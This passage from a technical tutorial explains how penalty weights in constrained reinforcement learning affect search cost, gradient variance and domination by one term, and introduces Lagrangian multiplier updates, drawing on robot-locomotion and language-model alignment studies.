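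Differences in units also make it hard to guess where to start the search. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) lists the reward terms for a legged robot that must also move an arm accurately. The weight is 0.05 for each step the robot stays in operation, 2.0 for following the commanded speed, and −400 for a failure that ends the episode. A grid of magnitudes from 0.1 to 10 would miss the first and last of these weights.

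Ramirez and colleagues note that the effect of a weight also depends on the shape of the objective and the costs as functions of the model's parameters, so a weight that works for one network architecture can fail for another. For example, a larger policy network might learn a quick route around the lava that a smaller one cannot represent, and the robot would then give up less reward by avoiding the lava.

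The most useful weight can also change within a single training run. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a six-legged, wheeled robot to stand up, using an algorithm that raised a weight while the robot broke the corresponding limit. The weight on falling over settled early, because the robot soon learned not to fall. The weights on its final pose, on hitting the floor with its body and on swinging its legs too fast rose gradually throughout training. The weight on tilting rose until the middle of training and then fell. *PhySA* (2026), which automatically edits a humanoid robot's reward between training phases, reports a similar shift, from a group of knee terms in the first phase to a single hip term two or three phases later.

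Both results show that a weight tuned on short runs may reflect a problem that the robot has solved by the end of a long one. They don't prove that fixed weights would have failed, because a weight that rises whenever the robot breaks a limit will change during training even if a suitable fixed weight exists.

### Smarter and automated search

A grid is one of the least efficient ways to search, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or other search strategies would reduce the work somewhat. They didn't test any of these, so their results show how badly a grid scales but not how much a better search would help.

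Random search, which draws each combination of weights at random, does better than a grid when some weights hardly matter. If only one of two weights matters, a 7 × 7 grid tries just seven values of it, while 49 random draws try 49. But when every weight has to be right, random search has the same difficulty as the grid. With the 20% bands described above, it would take about 16,000 runs on average to find three good weights at once.

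Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how untried settings would perform, and uses the predictions to choose the next run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews its use in robotics, where it is well established. When behaviour changes smoothly with the weights, Bayesian optimisation should need far fewer runs than a grid search. Sudden jumps in behaviour and noisy runs make its predictions less reliable. Each data point here also requires a whole training run, whereas tuning a controller directly may need only one trial of the robot per data point.

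Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, reject methods of this type for their own problem because fitting the model would first take many training runs. However, they search over entire reward programs, written as code by a language model, and a handful of numerical weights is much easier to model. Automated search is slow on the robot and power-grid tasks they study, where one training run takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. When they analysed an existing search method on seven robot-hand tasks, they found that 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor informed any later proposal. Their replacement, an AI agent that can consult the full record of past runs, raised the success rate on ten such tasks by 29.9% over the average of the rival methods with the same number of runs.

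An AI agent can also tune existing terms one at a time. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, had a language-model agent train a four-legged robot to walk on rough ground, with a person setting the broad direction. The agent launched more than 70 runs in 14 waves. Harsh penalties early on made the robot collapse at once, and moderate ones worked much better. In the later waves the agent changed single weights and then combined the changes that had helped. The error in following the commanded speed fell from about 0.29 in the eighth wave to 0.263 in the twelfth, and the last two waves of adjustments brought no improvement.

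Seventy runs is a tiny fraction of any full grid over that many terms, so this is good evidence that not every search needs n^K runs. But the agent was trying to improve the robot's walking, with no set of limits that the robot had to meet. Many of the runs also went to simulator crashes, so it is hard to tell how many runs weight tuning alone required.

Tuning the weights may still not be enough. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested weight tuning on reward functions for a racing game. It improved the results in one case. In another, the cars finished in better positions but collided more often, and they didn't match the reference reward.

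### Where the search is easier

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated human arm movements, found that wide ranges of weights worked. Without an effort term in the reward, any bonus between 0.5 and 100 for completing a choice task gave 100% accuracy, and weights on the distance to the target could vary a thousandfold with hardly any effect. The bonus and the distance term barely compete because both favour moving the arm to the target. Effort competes with reaching the target, and too large an effort weight made the simulated person fail the task. The study judged the results by accuracy and natural-looking movement, which are looser criteria than a numerical limit on each cost.

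A grid search can also find weights that meet real limits. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong simulated a 60-kilogram walking robot that had to keep its sideways and forward tilt below about 10 degrees. The best fixed penalty from their grid search broke the limits only three times in 25,000 steps of training. But the robot walked at about 0.3 metres per second, while one with automatically adjusted weights reached 0.6 with about as few violations.

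Faster simulators also make it more practical to try every combination of weights. Many humanoid rewards have more than 20 terms, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) keeps the number small, partly so that designers can sweep the weights quickly. At 15 minutes a run on one machine, testing seven values per weight takes about 12 hours for two weights (49 runs), three and a half days for three (343 runs), and almost six months for five, before any repeats with different seeds.

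### Thresholds are numbers too

A designer with K constraints has to choose K thresholds, which is as many numbers as K weights, but chooses them differently. Ishihara and colleagues required the standing robot's hip joints to turn at no more than 2 radians per second, so that its legs wouldn't swing dangerously. An engineer can take such a limit from the hardware or from a safety rule before training. No comparable source exists for how much reward to subtract for a fast leg swing.

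The designer can also check whether the finished policy meets a threshold. When Ishihara and colleagues applied all five of their constraints, the fastest joint movement averaged 1.67 radians per second, which was within the limit. The robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time, above the limit of zero.

Ishihara and colleagues also compared constraints with five hand-designed rewards. None of the five rewards got the robot into the upright pose, but a version with only two kinds of constraint, on the final pose and on falling, did. Five is a small sample, and they don't claim that no reward function could work.

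A designer who automates the search over weights still has to state limits if some behaviours are unacceptable. The search has to rank the trained agents, and the ranking then needs a rule such as "the highest return among agents that meet every limit". The search is therefore extra work on top of stating the limits.

A weakness of thresholds is that they can contradict each other. In the monitoring task with three places, a designer could ask for 60% of the time in R_1 and 60% in R_2, which no policy can achieve. That conflict is easy to spot, but limits on speed, energy and route length may conflict only because of the layout of the environment, and the designer may not find out until training fails. A weighted sum always has a best policy, so contradictory goals produce a compromise without any warning.

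Sometimes the designer has no particular limit in mind and wants to see how much reward the agent would lose at each level of energy use or delay. A sweep over thresholds then also needs n^K runs, one for each combination of limits.

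## How penalty weights add noise to the gradient

A penalty weight that sets the right trade-off can still make training slow and erratic, because it also multiplies the sampling error in the gradient of the cost it penalizes.

### The variance of a weighted sum

The gradient has one coordinate for each parameter of the policy network. For a single coordinate, let g_R be the batch's estimate of the reward gradient and g_k its estimate of the gradient of cost k. The estimate for the weighted sum is

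g = g_R − Σ w_k g_k

Each estimate is its true value plus an error, so the error in g is e_R − Σ w_k e_k. Squaring this error and averaging over all the batches that the algorithm might have drawn gives the variance:

Var(g) = Var(g_R) + Σ w_k² Var(g_k) − 2 Σ w_k Cov(g_R, g_k) + 2 Σ_{j<k} w_j w_k Cov(g_j, g_k)

The covariance of two estimates is positive if their errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. It is rarely zero here because all the estimates are computed from the same sampled actions.

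A positive covariance between the reward and a cost reduces the total variance, because the cost is subtracted from the reward. If a batch overstates both the benefit of a shortcut and the lava cost of taking it, the two errors partly cancel. A positive covariance between two costs increases the variance, while a negative one reduces it, for example when a batch with too many long detours understates the lava cost and overstates the energy cost.

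With one cost, the total variance is smaller than the reward gradient's variance for any weight between 0 and 2 Cov(g_R, g_1) / Var(g_1). Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. The total variance is then 0.75 at a weight of 0.5, 1 at a weight of 1, and 91 at a weight of 10. When a designer raises one weight alone, the covariance terms that include it grow in proportion to the weight, but its variance term grows with the square of the weight, so any cancellation soon becomes negligible.

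Redundant costs add the most noise because their errors are correlated. Suppose the reward estimate and five cost estimates each have a standard deviation of 1, and each cost has a weight of 2. The standard deviation of the total is about 4.6 if the errors are independent, and can reach 11 if they all shift the total in the same direction.

### A rare violation

Suppose the robot destroys itself in one episode out of a thousand, and the designer gives this event a weight of 100. The penalty per episode averages 0.1, but its standard deviation is 100 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.16. Over N independent episodes, the standard error of the average is 3.16 / √N. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the mean, or 0.01, the algorithm needs (3.16 / 0.01)², or about 100,000 episodes.

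Training batches are usually much smaller. A batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing no violations, in which case the penalty has no effect on the estimate. A batch with three violations overstates the average penalty threefold. The policy gradient also multiplies each episode's penalty by a term for the actions taken, which adds variation.

Raw variance is a poor measure of this problem because it can shrink just by the quantity itself shrinking. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) therefore uses relative variance, the variance divided by the square of the true value. It proves that, under some regularity conditions, for a violation of probability p and a batch of N episodes, the relative variance of both the estimated violation rate and its gradient is of order 1/(pN). With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 1, so the typical error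 is about as large as the quantity itself.

They also measured the effect in a small grid world with icy squares, over 30 random seeds. The relative variance of the constraint and its gradient rose as they lowered the permitted probability of exceeding a cost limit, even though the algorithm used a learned value estimator to reduce noise. The result supports the rare-event calculation, but the experiment didn't vary a penalty weight, so it doesn't test the w² term, which follows from algebra.

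One remedy is to use a less sparse signal. Tangri and Calliess replace the yes-or-no violation with a bound computed from the mean and variance of the cost over all episodes, so near misses also provide information. The relative variance then depends on how often any cost occurs, and in the grid world it stayed flat. But the bound is conservative. On a navigation task, their method and one based on the average cost of the worst episodes each kept the violation rate within 2% in 87% of runs, but theirs had a return of 4.0, compared with 6.4 for the other.

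A simulator can also make violations happen more often and count each one for less, a technique called importance sampling. If it raised the violation rate in the example from 0.001 to 0.1 and counted each violation at a hundredth of its weight, the mean penalty would still be 0.1, but the standard deviation would be 0.3, and about 900 episodes would be enough. This assumes the ideal case, in which every violating episode becomes exactly 100 times as likely. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, train an adversary to provoke failures in this way, and report using orders of magnitude fewer samples than their baselines. However, they evaluate a fixed policy, whereas the ways a policy fails keep changing during training.

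### What a larger weight drowns out

Raising a cost's weight multiplies its true gradient and its standard error equally, so the estimate of that gradient stays just as reliable. In the robot example, 100,000 episodes are enough to estimate it whether the weight is 1 or 100. But the total noise grows while the signals from the reward and the other costs stay the same size, which makes those signals harder to detect.

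Suppose that in one coordinate the true gradients are 0.2 for reward, 0.05 for lava and 0.1 for energy. Their estimates have independent errors, with a standard error of 0.1 for reward and 0.05 for each of the other two. The energy weight is 1. The last three columns of the table show the size of each weighted gradient divided by the total noise.

| Lava weight | Total noise | Lava | Reward | Energy |
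|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Raising the lava weight makes the lava signal clearer, but its signal-to-noise ratio never exceeds 1, the value it has on its own. At a lava weight of 10, the batch would have to be 17.5 times as large for the reward signal to be as clear as it is at a weight of 1.

Large weights also force smaller steps. If an update moves the parameters by η times the estimated gradient, the expected improvement is at least

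η‖G‖² − (L/2) · η² · (‖G‖² + V)

Here G is the true gradient, V is the variance summed over all coordinates, and L is a bound on how sharply the objective curves. The best step size η under this bound is ‖G‖² / (L(‖G‖² + V)). Once the penalty dominates, ‖G‖² and V both grow as w², so V/‖G‖² approaches the relative variance of the cost gradient. If this ratio is 9, the best step is only a tenth as long as with exact gradients. L also grows in proportion to w, so the best step size shrinks as 1/w. The cost's contribution to each update (η times w times its gradient) then stays roughly constant, while the reward's contribution shrinks as 1/w.

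Constrained training can need a very small learning rate. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes tuning a standard constrained algorithm on a navigation task, where raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the policy's return to about zero. The comparison does not separate gradient noise from other causes of instability.

### Batch size, clipping and adaptive optimisers

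The variance of an average of independent samples falls as 1/N. When one penalty supplies most of the noise, doubling its weight therefore requires a batch four times as large to keep the total noise the same. Larger batches leave fewer updates for the same amount of experience. Roy and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when their algorithm adjusted its own weights. They note that adjusting after every step would rely on a single sample of each cost, while freezing the policy until a full batch arrives makes learning much less sample-efficient.

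Many training programs also clip the gradient, scaling it down to a set length if it is longer. This prevents destructive jumps, but it also changes the trade-off that the designer chose. Suppose one batch in ten contains a violation, which produces a penalty gradient of length 20. If the violations all push in the same direction, the average penalty gradient has length 2. With a clipping limit of 1, the average is at most 0.1. Doubling the weight makes no difference, because a gradient of length 40 is also cut to 1. In the batches with a violation, clipping also shrinks the reward gradient about twentyfold.

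Adam, a widely used optimiser, sets the step for each parameter by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant therefore barely changes the step. If a noisy penalty dominates the gradient, the denominator grows in proportion to the penalty weight w, and the reward's contribution to each step shrinks as 1/w, even at a fixed learning rate.

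A rare violation also has a lasting effect. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual settings, the first average covers about ten updates and the second about a thousand. Suppose the gradient in one coordinate is normally 0.1, and a violation produces a single value of 10. The spike's effect on the first average mostly fades within about 20 updates, but its effect on the second cuts ordinary steps to 30% of their normal size. A thousand updates later, they are still less than half their normal size.

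### One critic or several

A critic is a network that predicts the total a policy will collect from each state. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from what the agent collected to get the advantage, which removes much of the variation unrelated to the chosen action. With several costs, one critic can predict the combined signal R − Σ w_k C_k, or separate critics can predict the reward and each cost. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind usually learn a separate critic for cost.

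If the penalty weights are fixed and the critics are linear functions fitted by least squares to the same features and data, one critic trained on the combined reward and penalties predicts exactly the weighted sum of the separate critics' predictions. This equivalence does not hold for neural networks with limited training. If rewards are around 1 and the penalty for a violation is 100, failing to predict a violation adds about 10,000 to the squared error, compared with about 1 for failing to predict a reward. Training then mostly reduces the combined critic's errors on violations, and the errors that remain there distort its estimate of which actions earn reward.

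The combined critic also becomes outdated when the weights change during training. Suppose a state's expected future cost is 20 and the algorithm raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.5. The correct combined value of that state drops by 10 at once, although the policy and the environment haven't changed. Until the critic adjusts, its advantages contain an error left over from the old multiplier. Separate critics remain correct, and the algorithm only has to combine their predictions with the new multiplier. Roy and colleagues give this reason for using one critic for the reward and one for each constraint, but they present it as a design argument rather than a result from a controlled comparison.

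Slower multiplier updates reduce the problem. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) follows the gradient of a single combined signal and updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a convergence result in which the critics learn fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. The critics can then track the current policy, but the penalty responds more slowly to a violation.

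Controlled comparisons on related problems favour separate predictions. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator on three rewards and compared a single output for all three with a separate output for each on a shared network. Separate outputs gave better results on all three rewards. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trained one policy in several environments, where the same state can have a different value in each. Separate outputs on a shared network again worked well, and a single-output critic did worse even when it was made about five times larger. Completely separate networks learned much more slowly, which suggests that critics benefit from sharing their lower layers. Neither experiment involved safety costs or changing multipliers, so they support the design only by analogy.

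Separate critics also leave the w² term in place, because the policy update still adds the weighted advantages. A cost critic can also fail. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* describes one that predicted a total cost of about −800 when the possible range was 0 to 100, and the return collapsed. The policy was minimising the predicted cost, so it was rewarded for finding actions whose cost the critic underestimated. Flooring the prediction at zero prevented this.

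Such errors are biases, so a larger batch doesn't remove them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) found that a biased cost critic prevented the agent from learning a safe policy when the critic also set the multiplier. It instead set the multiplier from the costs of real episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found another source of bias. Many benchmarks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, but most algorithms predict changes in that sum using advantages defined for an endless, discounted task. In a simple test, the relative error of these predictions exceeded 100%.

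### Why smooth penalties need large coefficients

A penalty can also apply only to the excess over a threshold. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) gives the square of the excess as the typical choice. With a coefficient ρ, this penalty is

(ρ/2) · max(0, J_k − d_k)²

Above the limit, a quadratic penalty has the gradient ρ(J_k − d_k)∇J_k, so it acts like a weight of ρ(J_k − d_k) on the cost. That weight shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the limit, but holding the policy there takes a weight equal to the optimal multiplier, λ*. The policy therefore settles above the limit, by about λ*/ρ. If λ* is 3 and the robot may exceed its 1% lava limit by at most 0.1 percentage points (0.001), ρ has to be about 3,000. No finite ρ removes the excess completely, although a penalty with a kink at the limit can.

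At that point the correct weight on the cost gradient is only 3, but the algorithm has to estimate the excess, and ρ multiplies the error in that estimate. With 2,500 independent steps, the standard error of the time in lava is about 0.002. Since ρ is 3,000, the weight has a standard error of 6, twice its correct value. In about 31% of batches, the measured time in lava is below the limit and the penalty disappears. In some others, the weight exceeds 9.

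The average weight is also wrong, because the penalty ignores negative excesses but counts positive ones in full. With normally distributed errors, the weight averages about 4.2 instead of 3. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* describes a related bias, which arises because the gradient of a penalty requires estimates of both the constraint's value and its gradient. Earlier work dealt with this bias by drawing extra samples, averaging over past updates or considering only constraints without randomness.

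The warning in *CSPO* about gradient variance concerns these large coefficients. The paper states that a quadratic penalty typically matches the original constrained problem only as ρ goes to infinity, and that large coefficients can also make the policy overly conservative. It bases the warning on the form of the penalty and gives no measurements to support it. The paper also acknowledges that its own method, which scales its correction by the steepness of the constraint, depends on cost gradients that may be noisy when costs are sparse.

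*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on these effects. Its algorithm adjusts the multipliers during training, but an extra term limits the multipliers' size, which makes the problem equivalent to one with a quadratic penalty. Doubling the penalty weight ρ halves the bound on the constraint violation that the penalty leaves and quadruples the bound on the variance of the policy gradient. For a fixed accuracy in solving the penalised problem, the bound on the number of updates doubles with exact gradients but grows eightfold with sampled ones. These are upper bounds under assumptions that neural networks may not meet, so actual training may slow down less.

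Montenegro and colleagues also point out that a designer can eliminate the excess by tightening the threshold in advance. If the robot would exceed its lava limit by 0.1 percentage points, the designer can lower the limit from 1% to 0.9%. This allows a smaller ρ, but the right margin depends on the optimal multipliers, which the designer doesn't know before training.

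## How one term comes to dominate the others

Even with exact gradients, a weighted sum can improve one goal at the expense of the rest. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) give two causes in *Safe and Balanced*. The gradients can differ in size, so the largest controls the update, or they can point in opposing directions, so progress on one goal undoes progress on another. A goal can also dominate when two costs measure nearly the same thing, because the sum then effectively counts it twice.

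### An example with two parameters

Suppose the robot's policy has only two parameters. The direction that raises the reward fastest is (1, 0). The direction that lowers the lava cost fastest is (0, 10), and the one that lowers the energy cost fastest is (0.6, −0.8). The last two oppose each other because going around the lava takes more energy.

The effect of a small update on a goal is the inner product of the update and the goal's direction, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. The goal improves if this sum is positive. The table shows the update for three sets of weights, with the change in each quantity per unit of step size.

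| Weights | Sum | Reward | Lava cost | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava 1, energy 1 | (1.6, 9.2) | +1.6 | −92 | +6.4 |
| Lava 0.1, energy 1 | (1.6, 0.2) | +1.6 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Lava 0.1, duplicate of lava 0.1, energy 1 | (1.6, 1.2) | +1.6 | −12 | 0 |

With equal weights, the energy cost rises even though the sum includes a penalty for it, because the lava direction is ten times as long as each of the other two and supplies almost all of the update. A lava weight of 0.1 brings all three to the same length, and every goal improves. Lava and energy still conflict as much as before, but the sum now lies in the narrow range of directions that lower both. Any lava weight between 0.08 and 0.2 would improve every goal.

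In the last row, the designer has added a heat-damage cost that applies on exactly the same steps as the lava cost. Each weight is reasonable on its own, but together they act as a lava weight of 0.2, and the energy cost stops improving.

A large gradient slows progress on the other goals even when it doesn't reverse that progress, because most algorithms limit the length of each update. An update of length 1 along (1.6, 9.2) raises the reward by 0.17, compared with 0.99 along (1.6, 0.2).

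Conflict can also weaken the penalties when the gradients are equally long. For two weighted cost-reducing directions a and b, the squared length of their sum is

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2 a·b

Lim and Yoo use the general form of this identity to explain why weighted sums go wrong with several constraints. If a and b both have length 1, their sum has length 2 when they point the same way, 1.41 at right angles, and 0.63 at the angle between lava and energy. If they point in exactly opposite directions, the sum is zero, so the policy receives no correction even if it breaks both limits.

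When one term dominates, the sum of the terms' gradients is still the correct gradient of the penalised reward. The dominance is a problem if the weights set a trade-off the designer didn't intend, or if early updates lead to a poor policy that later updates can't escape.

### Conflicting, redundant and independent constraints

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify pairs of constraints by the angle between their cost gradients. They use the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by both lengths:

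cos(g_i, g_j) = g_i · g_j / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_j‖)

It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Given cutoffs σ, κ and η between 0 and 1, two constraints are

- conflicting if the cosine is −σ or lower,
- redundant if it is κ or higher,
- independent if it lies between −η and η.

Depending on the cutoffs, some pairs may fit none of these definitions. Lava and energy have a cosine of −0.8, so they conflict at any σ up to 0.8. The lava cost and its duplicate have a cosine of 1. Changing the weights doesn't change these values, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. The definitions also omit the reward, which can conflict with a cost in the same way.

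Yao and colleagues illustrate the terms with a car that has to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In their example, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane keeping conflicts with the minimum speed. These labels hold only for the current policy. If the car later learns to drive fast enough to come up behind a stopped lorry, it may have to leave its lane to avoid a collision, and lane keeping will then conflict with collision avoidance.

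Yao and colleagues say that simply averaging the constraint gradients should, in principle, lead to the best policy, even when costs are redundant or conflicting. Problems arise because the agent learns from its own behaviour. Redundant costs make it too cautious, and conflicting costs can keep it from exploring.

The angles also depend on how the programmer writes the policy. If the second parameter in the example were measured in units a tenth of the size, the second coordinate of every gradient would shrink tenfold. The lava and energy directions would become (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.08), with a cosine of only −0.13, although the robot would behave the same. Lim and Yoo criticise ordinary angles for this kind of reason. They instead measure an update by how much it changes the action probabilities, a measure that doesn't depend on the units of the parameters.

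### How domination looks in training

The simplest symptom is an agent that ignores one of its rules. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, added up to four goals, such as a set stride length or hip height, to a simulated running humanoid. As the number of goals grew, standard training tended to settle on policies that optimised a single term. Differences in reward scale are unlikely to be the main reason, because the robot earned a fixed bonus whenever it met a goal, and the bonuses were set to carry similar weight. But no method could have met some combinations of goals, such as the lowest energy use with the longest stride.

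Munn and colleagues also counted conflicts between reward terms on 13 standard robot tasks. They counted a pair of terms as conflicting when their gradients were more than 90 degrees apart, and averaged the count over training. The average ranged from 0.15 pairs for a quadcopter to about 31 for a two-legged robot that had to walk and manipulate objects at the same time. Part of this difference arises because tasks with more reward terms have more pairs.

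Another symptom is an agent that hardly moves. Suppose a half-trained robot gains 0.01 of reward per step by walking, and loses 0.004 to each of three penalties, for collisions, energy use and speed. With any two of these penalties, walking still scores more than standing still, which scores 0. With all three, walking scores −0.002 per step. A skilled robot might gain far more and collide far less, but this one stops walking before it can acquire the skill.

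Yao and colleagues observed something like this when they trained agents to move in a circle. They limited how often the agent left a boundary, exceeded a top speed or fell below a minimum speed, and added up the cost gradients with automatically adjusted weights. With one of the learning algorithms, a simulated ball earned a reward of about zero and exceeded its worst-violated limit 3.6 times over. The agent is rewarded for moving around the circle, so the near-zero reward suggests that the ball barely moved. Another method in the same study earned 253 within every limit, so the task was feasible.

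With only the boundary and top-speed limits, which are often redundant, the typical failure was excessive caution. A simulated car used 61% of the allowance on its tightest limit and earned a reward of 137. When the same algorithm penalised only the worst-violated limit at each update, the car used 81% of the allowance and earned 166.

Language models can be overcautious in a similar way. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, used a weighted sum of several scores to train a small model to write summaries. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about four. They became more faithful to the source, since a four-token summary has little room for errors, but their score for covering the content fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

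When one term dominates, training can also leave some costs far below their limits and others above them. Suppose an agent should spend at most 1% of its time in lava and at most 1% with low energy, and the penalty weights are 10 and 1. Training cuts the time in lava from 5% to 0.1% but raises the time with low energy from 1% to 4%. The total penalty falls from 0.51 to 0.05, so a designer who watches only the total will think that training is going well. Plotting each cost against its own limit shows that the time with low energy is now four times its limit.

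Similar symptoms can have other causes, such as a poorly chosen trade-off or a noisy gradient. To check for domination, a designer can record the inner product of each goal's direction with the whole update, which shows directly whether the update helps that goal. This requires computing a separate gradient for each term.

As a different check, Lu and Jiang also trained a model on each goal alone. On mathematics problems, a model trained only for accuracy ended at 54%, compared with 36% for one trained on accuracy, clarity and brevity together. Accuracy fell 6 percentage points from its peak in the model trained only for accuracy and 14 in the model trained on all three goals, so combining the goals caused most of the 14-point drop but not all of it. The result also depended on the model. With the same procedure, a newer model of similar size improved on all three goals under most of the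 methods Lu and Jiang tried for combining them.

### Why rescaling once is not enough

Dividing each cost by the length of its gradient at the start of training removes arbitrary differences in units, such as between joules and collisions. But these lengths change as the policy improves, so one term can still come to dominate later.

Suppose the probability p of stepping into lava depends on one parameter through the logistic function, the two-option version of softmax. The gradient of p is then p(1 − p). An untrained robot rarely gets as far as the lava, so p might be 0.001 and the gradient about 0.001. Once the robot can walk well, p might be 0.2 and the gradient 0.16. If the designer scaled the lava gradient to length 1 at the start, its length is now about 160, and the lava penalty dominates just as the robot begins to make progress. When the robot learns to avoid the lava and p drops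 to 0.01, the length falls back to about 10.

Much smaller changes can make a well-chosen set of weights stop working. In the two-parameter example, a lava weight of 0.1 improves all three goals only while the length of the lava direction is between 8 and 20. If that length shrinks from 10 to 7, the sum becomes (1.6, −0.1) and the lava cost starts to rise.

According to *GoLongRL* (2026), tasks with more variable rewards can also dominate when a language model learns several tasks at once, because the size of a task's gradient depends on how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt. The paper predicts that graded scores will vary more than right-or-wrong ones, which seems doubtful as a general rule. Among scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, those that are always 0 or 1 vary the most. Graded scores vary more mainly when the model's answers to a prompt are all wrong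 or all right, because right-or-wrong scores then don't vary at all. The variance of both kinds of score changes as the model learns.

A gradient can also grow because the model is getting better at its goal. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), which is about training on several kinds of human preference, warns that once a model distinguishes good from bad examples well on one dimension, that dimension can have a large gradient and overwhelm the others. To prevent this, it proposes leaving out dimensions at random during training.

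The angles change too. Suppose the lava direction stays at (0, 10) but the energy direction turns from (0.6, −0.8) to (0, −1). With weights of 0.1 and 1, the penalties now cancel and neither cost improves. No other weights would help, because the directions are opposite, so any update that lowers one cost raises the other.

Lim and Yoo give a bound on how far a cost gradient can turn in a single update. If ν is its length, L limits how sharply the cost curves and δ limits how much the policy may change, the angle is at most

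arcsin( L√(2δ) / ν )

as long as L√(2δ) is smaller than ν. With δ = 0.001 and L = 5, a gradient of length 1 can turn by up to 13 degrees, and one of length 0.25 by up to 63 degrees. These are worst cases, but they show that short gradients are the least stable. The angle a designer measures for a cost that is barely active may therefore say little about its angle a few updates later.

For language models, Lu and Jiang derive a formula that combines size and direction. If r_m is the score for goal m, w_j is the weight on goal j and η is a small step size, one idealised update changes the average of r_m by approximately

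η · Σ_j w_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

The sum includes goal m itself, which contributes w_m times the variance of its own score. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 5% of the time and a short answer 50% of the time, but never both at once. Correctness has a variance of 0.0475 and a covariance of −0.025 with brevity. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 1.5 on brevity, accuracy rises at first, at a rate of 0.0475 − 1.5 × 0.025 = 0.01. Once 80% of the answers are short and about 5% are still correct, the covariance is −0.04. The rate is now 0.0475 − 1.5 × 0.04 = −0.0125, so accuracy falls even though the weights have not changed.

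The sign of the formula is a useful but incomplete warning. In Lu and Jiang's experiments on following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total score on 42% of training prompts, and it declined. But summary coverage collapsed even though its covariance was negative on only about 2% of prompts. The formula describes a single small update, so it can't predict the result of hundreds of updates.

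Rescaling the gradients at every update would keep their lengths equal, but it would also change the trade-off the designer chose. It leaves the angles between them unchanged, so it can't resolve conflicts or remove double counting.

### When one cost should dominate

If a policy is badly violating one limit, the designer may want that constraint to control the updates for a while. In Gu and colleagues' algorithm, when the policy breaks a hard limit, the update follows only that constraint's gradient. Training returns to the other goals once the policy meets all its limits.

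Suppose both limits in the two-parameter example are 0.1, the lava cost is 0.5 and the energy cost is 0.05. With equal weights and a step size of 0.001, each update lowers the lava cost by 0.092 and raises the energy cost by 0.0064. If the gradients stay roughly constant, five updates bring the lava cost down to 0.04 and the energy cost up to only 0.082. Both limits then hold, although the lava penalty dominated every update. Further updates with the same weights would use up the remaining energy allowance to reduce the lava cost more than the designer required.

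Treating every violated limit alike can be worse. Lim and Yoo trained a two-legged robot to reach goals under six limits, and it exceeded its limits on body tilt and height by a factor of about 30. The gradients for those two limits were much larger than those for energy and obstacle contact. One method they tested tried to reduce all the violations together, regardless of how far the robot exceeded each limit. It produced large weights that corrected little, and put almost no weight on the limits that most needed correction.

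## Letting the algorithm adjust the weights

Instead of training one agent per set of weights, the algorithm can change the weights within a single run, guided by the designer's thresholds. These adjustable weights are the multipliers λ_1 to λ_K. They usually start at zero, and training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of behaviour.
2. Estimate each average cost J_k from the batch.
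3. Raise the multiplier of every cost that is above its threshold, and lower the multiplier of every cost that is below, but never past zero.
4. Update the policy on the reward minus each cost times its new multiplier.

The third step follows the rule

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k − d_k))

where η is the dual step size. The fourth step is the same as in a weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case with η = 0, in which the multipliers never leave their starting values.

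This procedure is called the Lagrangian method because it adjusts the policy to maximise the Lagrangian described earlier and the multipliers to minimise it. Roy and colleagues trace it to work by Uzawa and others in 1958. Safe RLHF applies the method to language models, with a multiplier on average harmfulness.

Suppose the robot may spend at most 1% of its time in lava and at most 1% with low energy, and η is 20. The table shows four updates, using made-up measurements.

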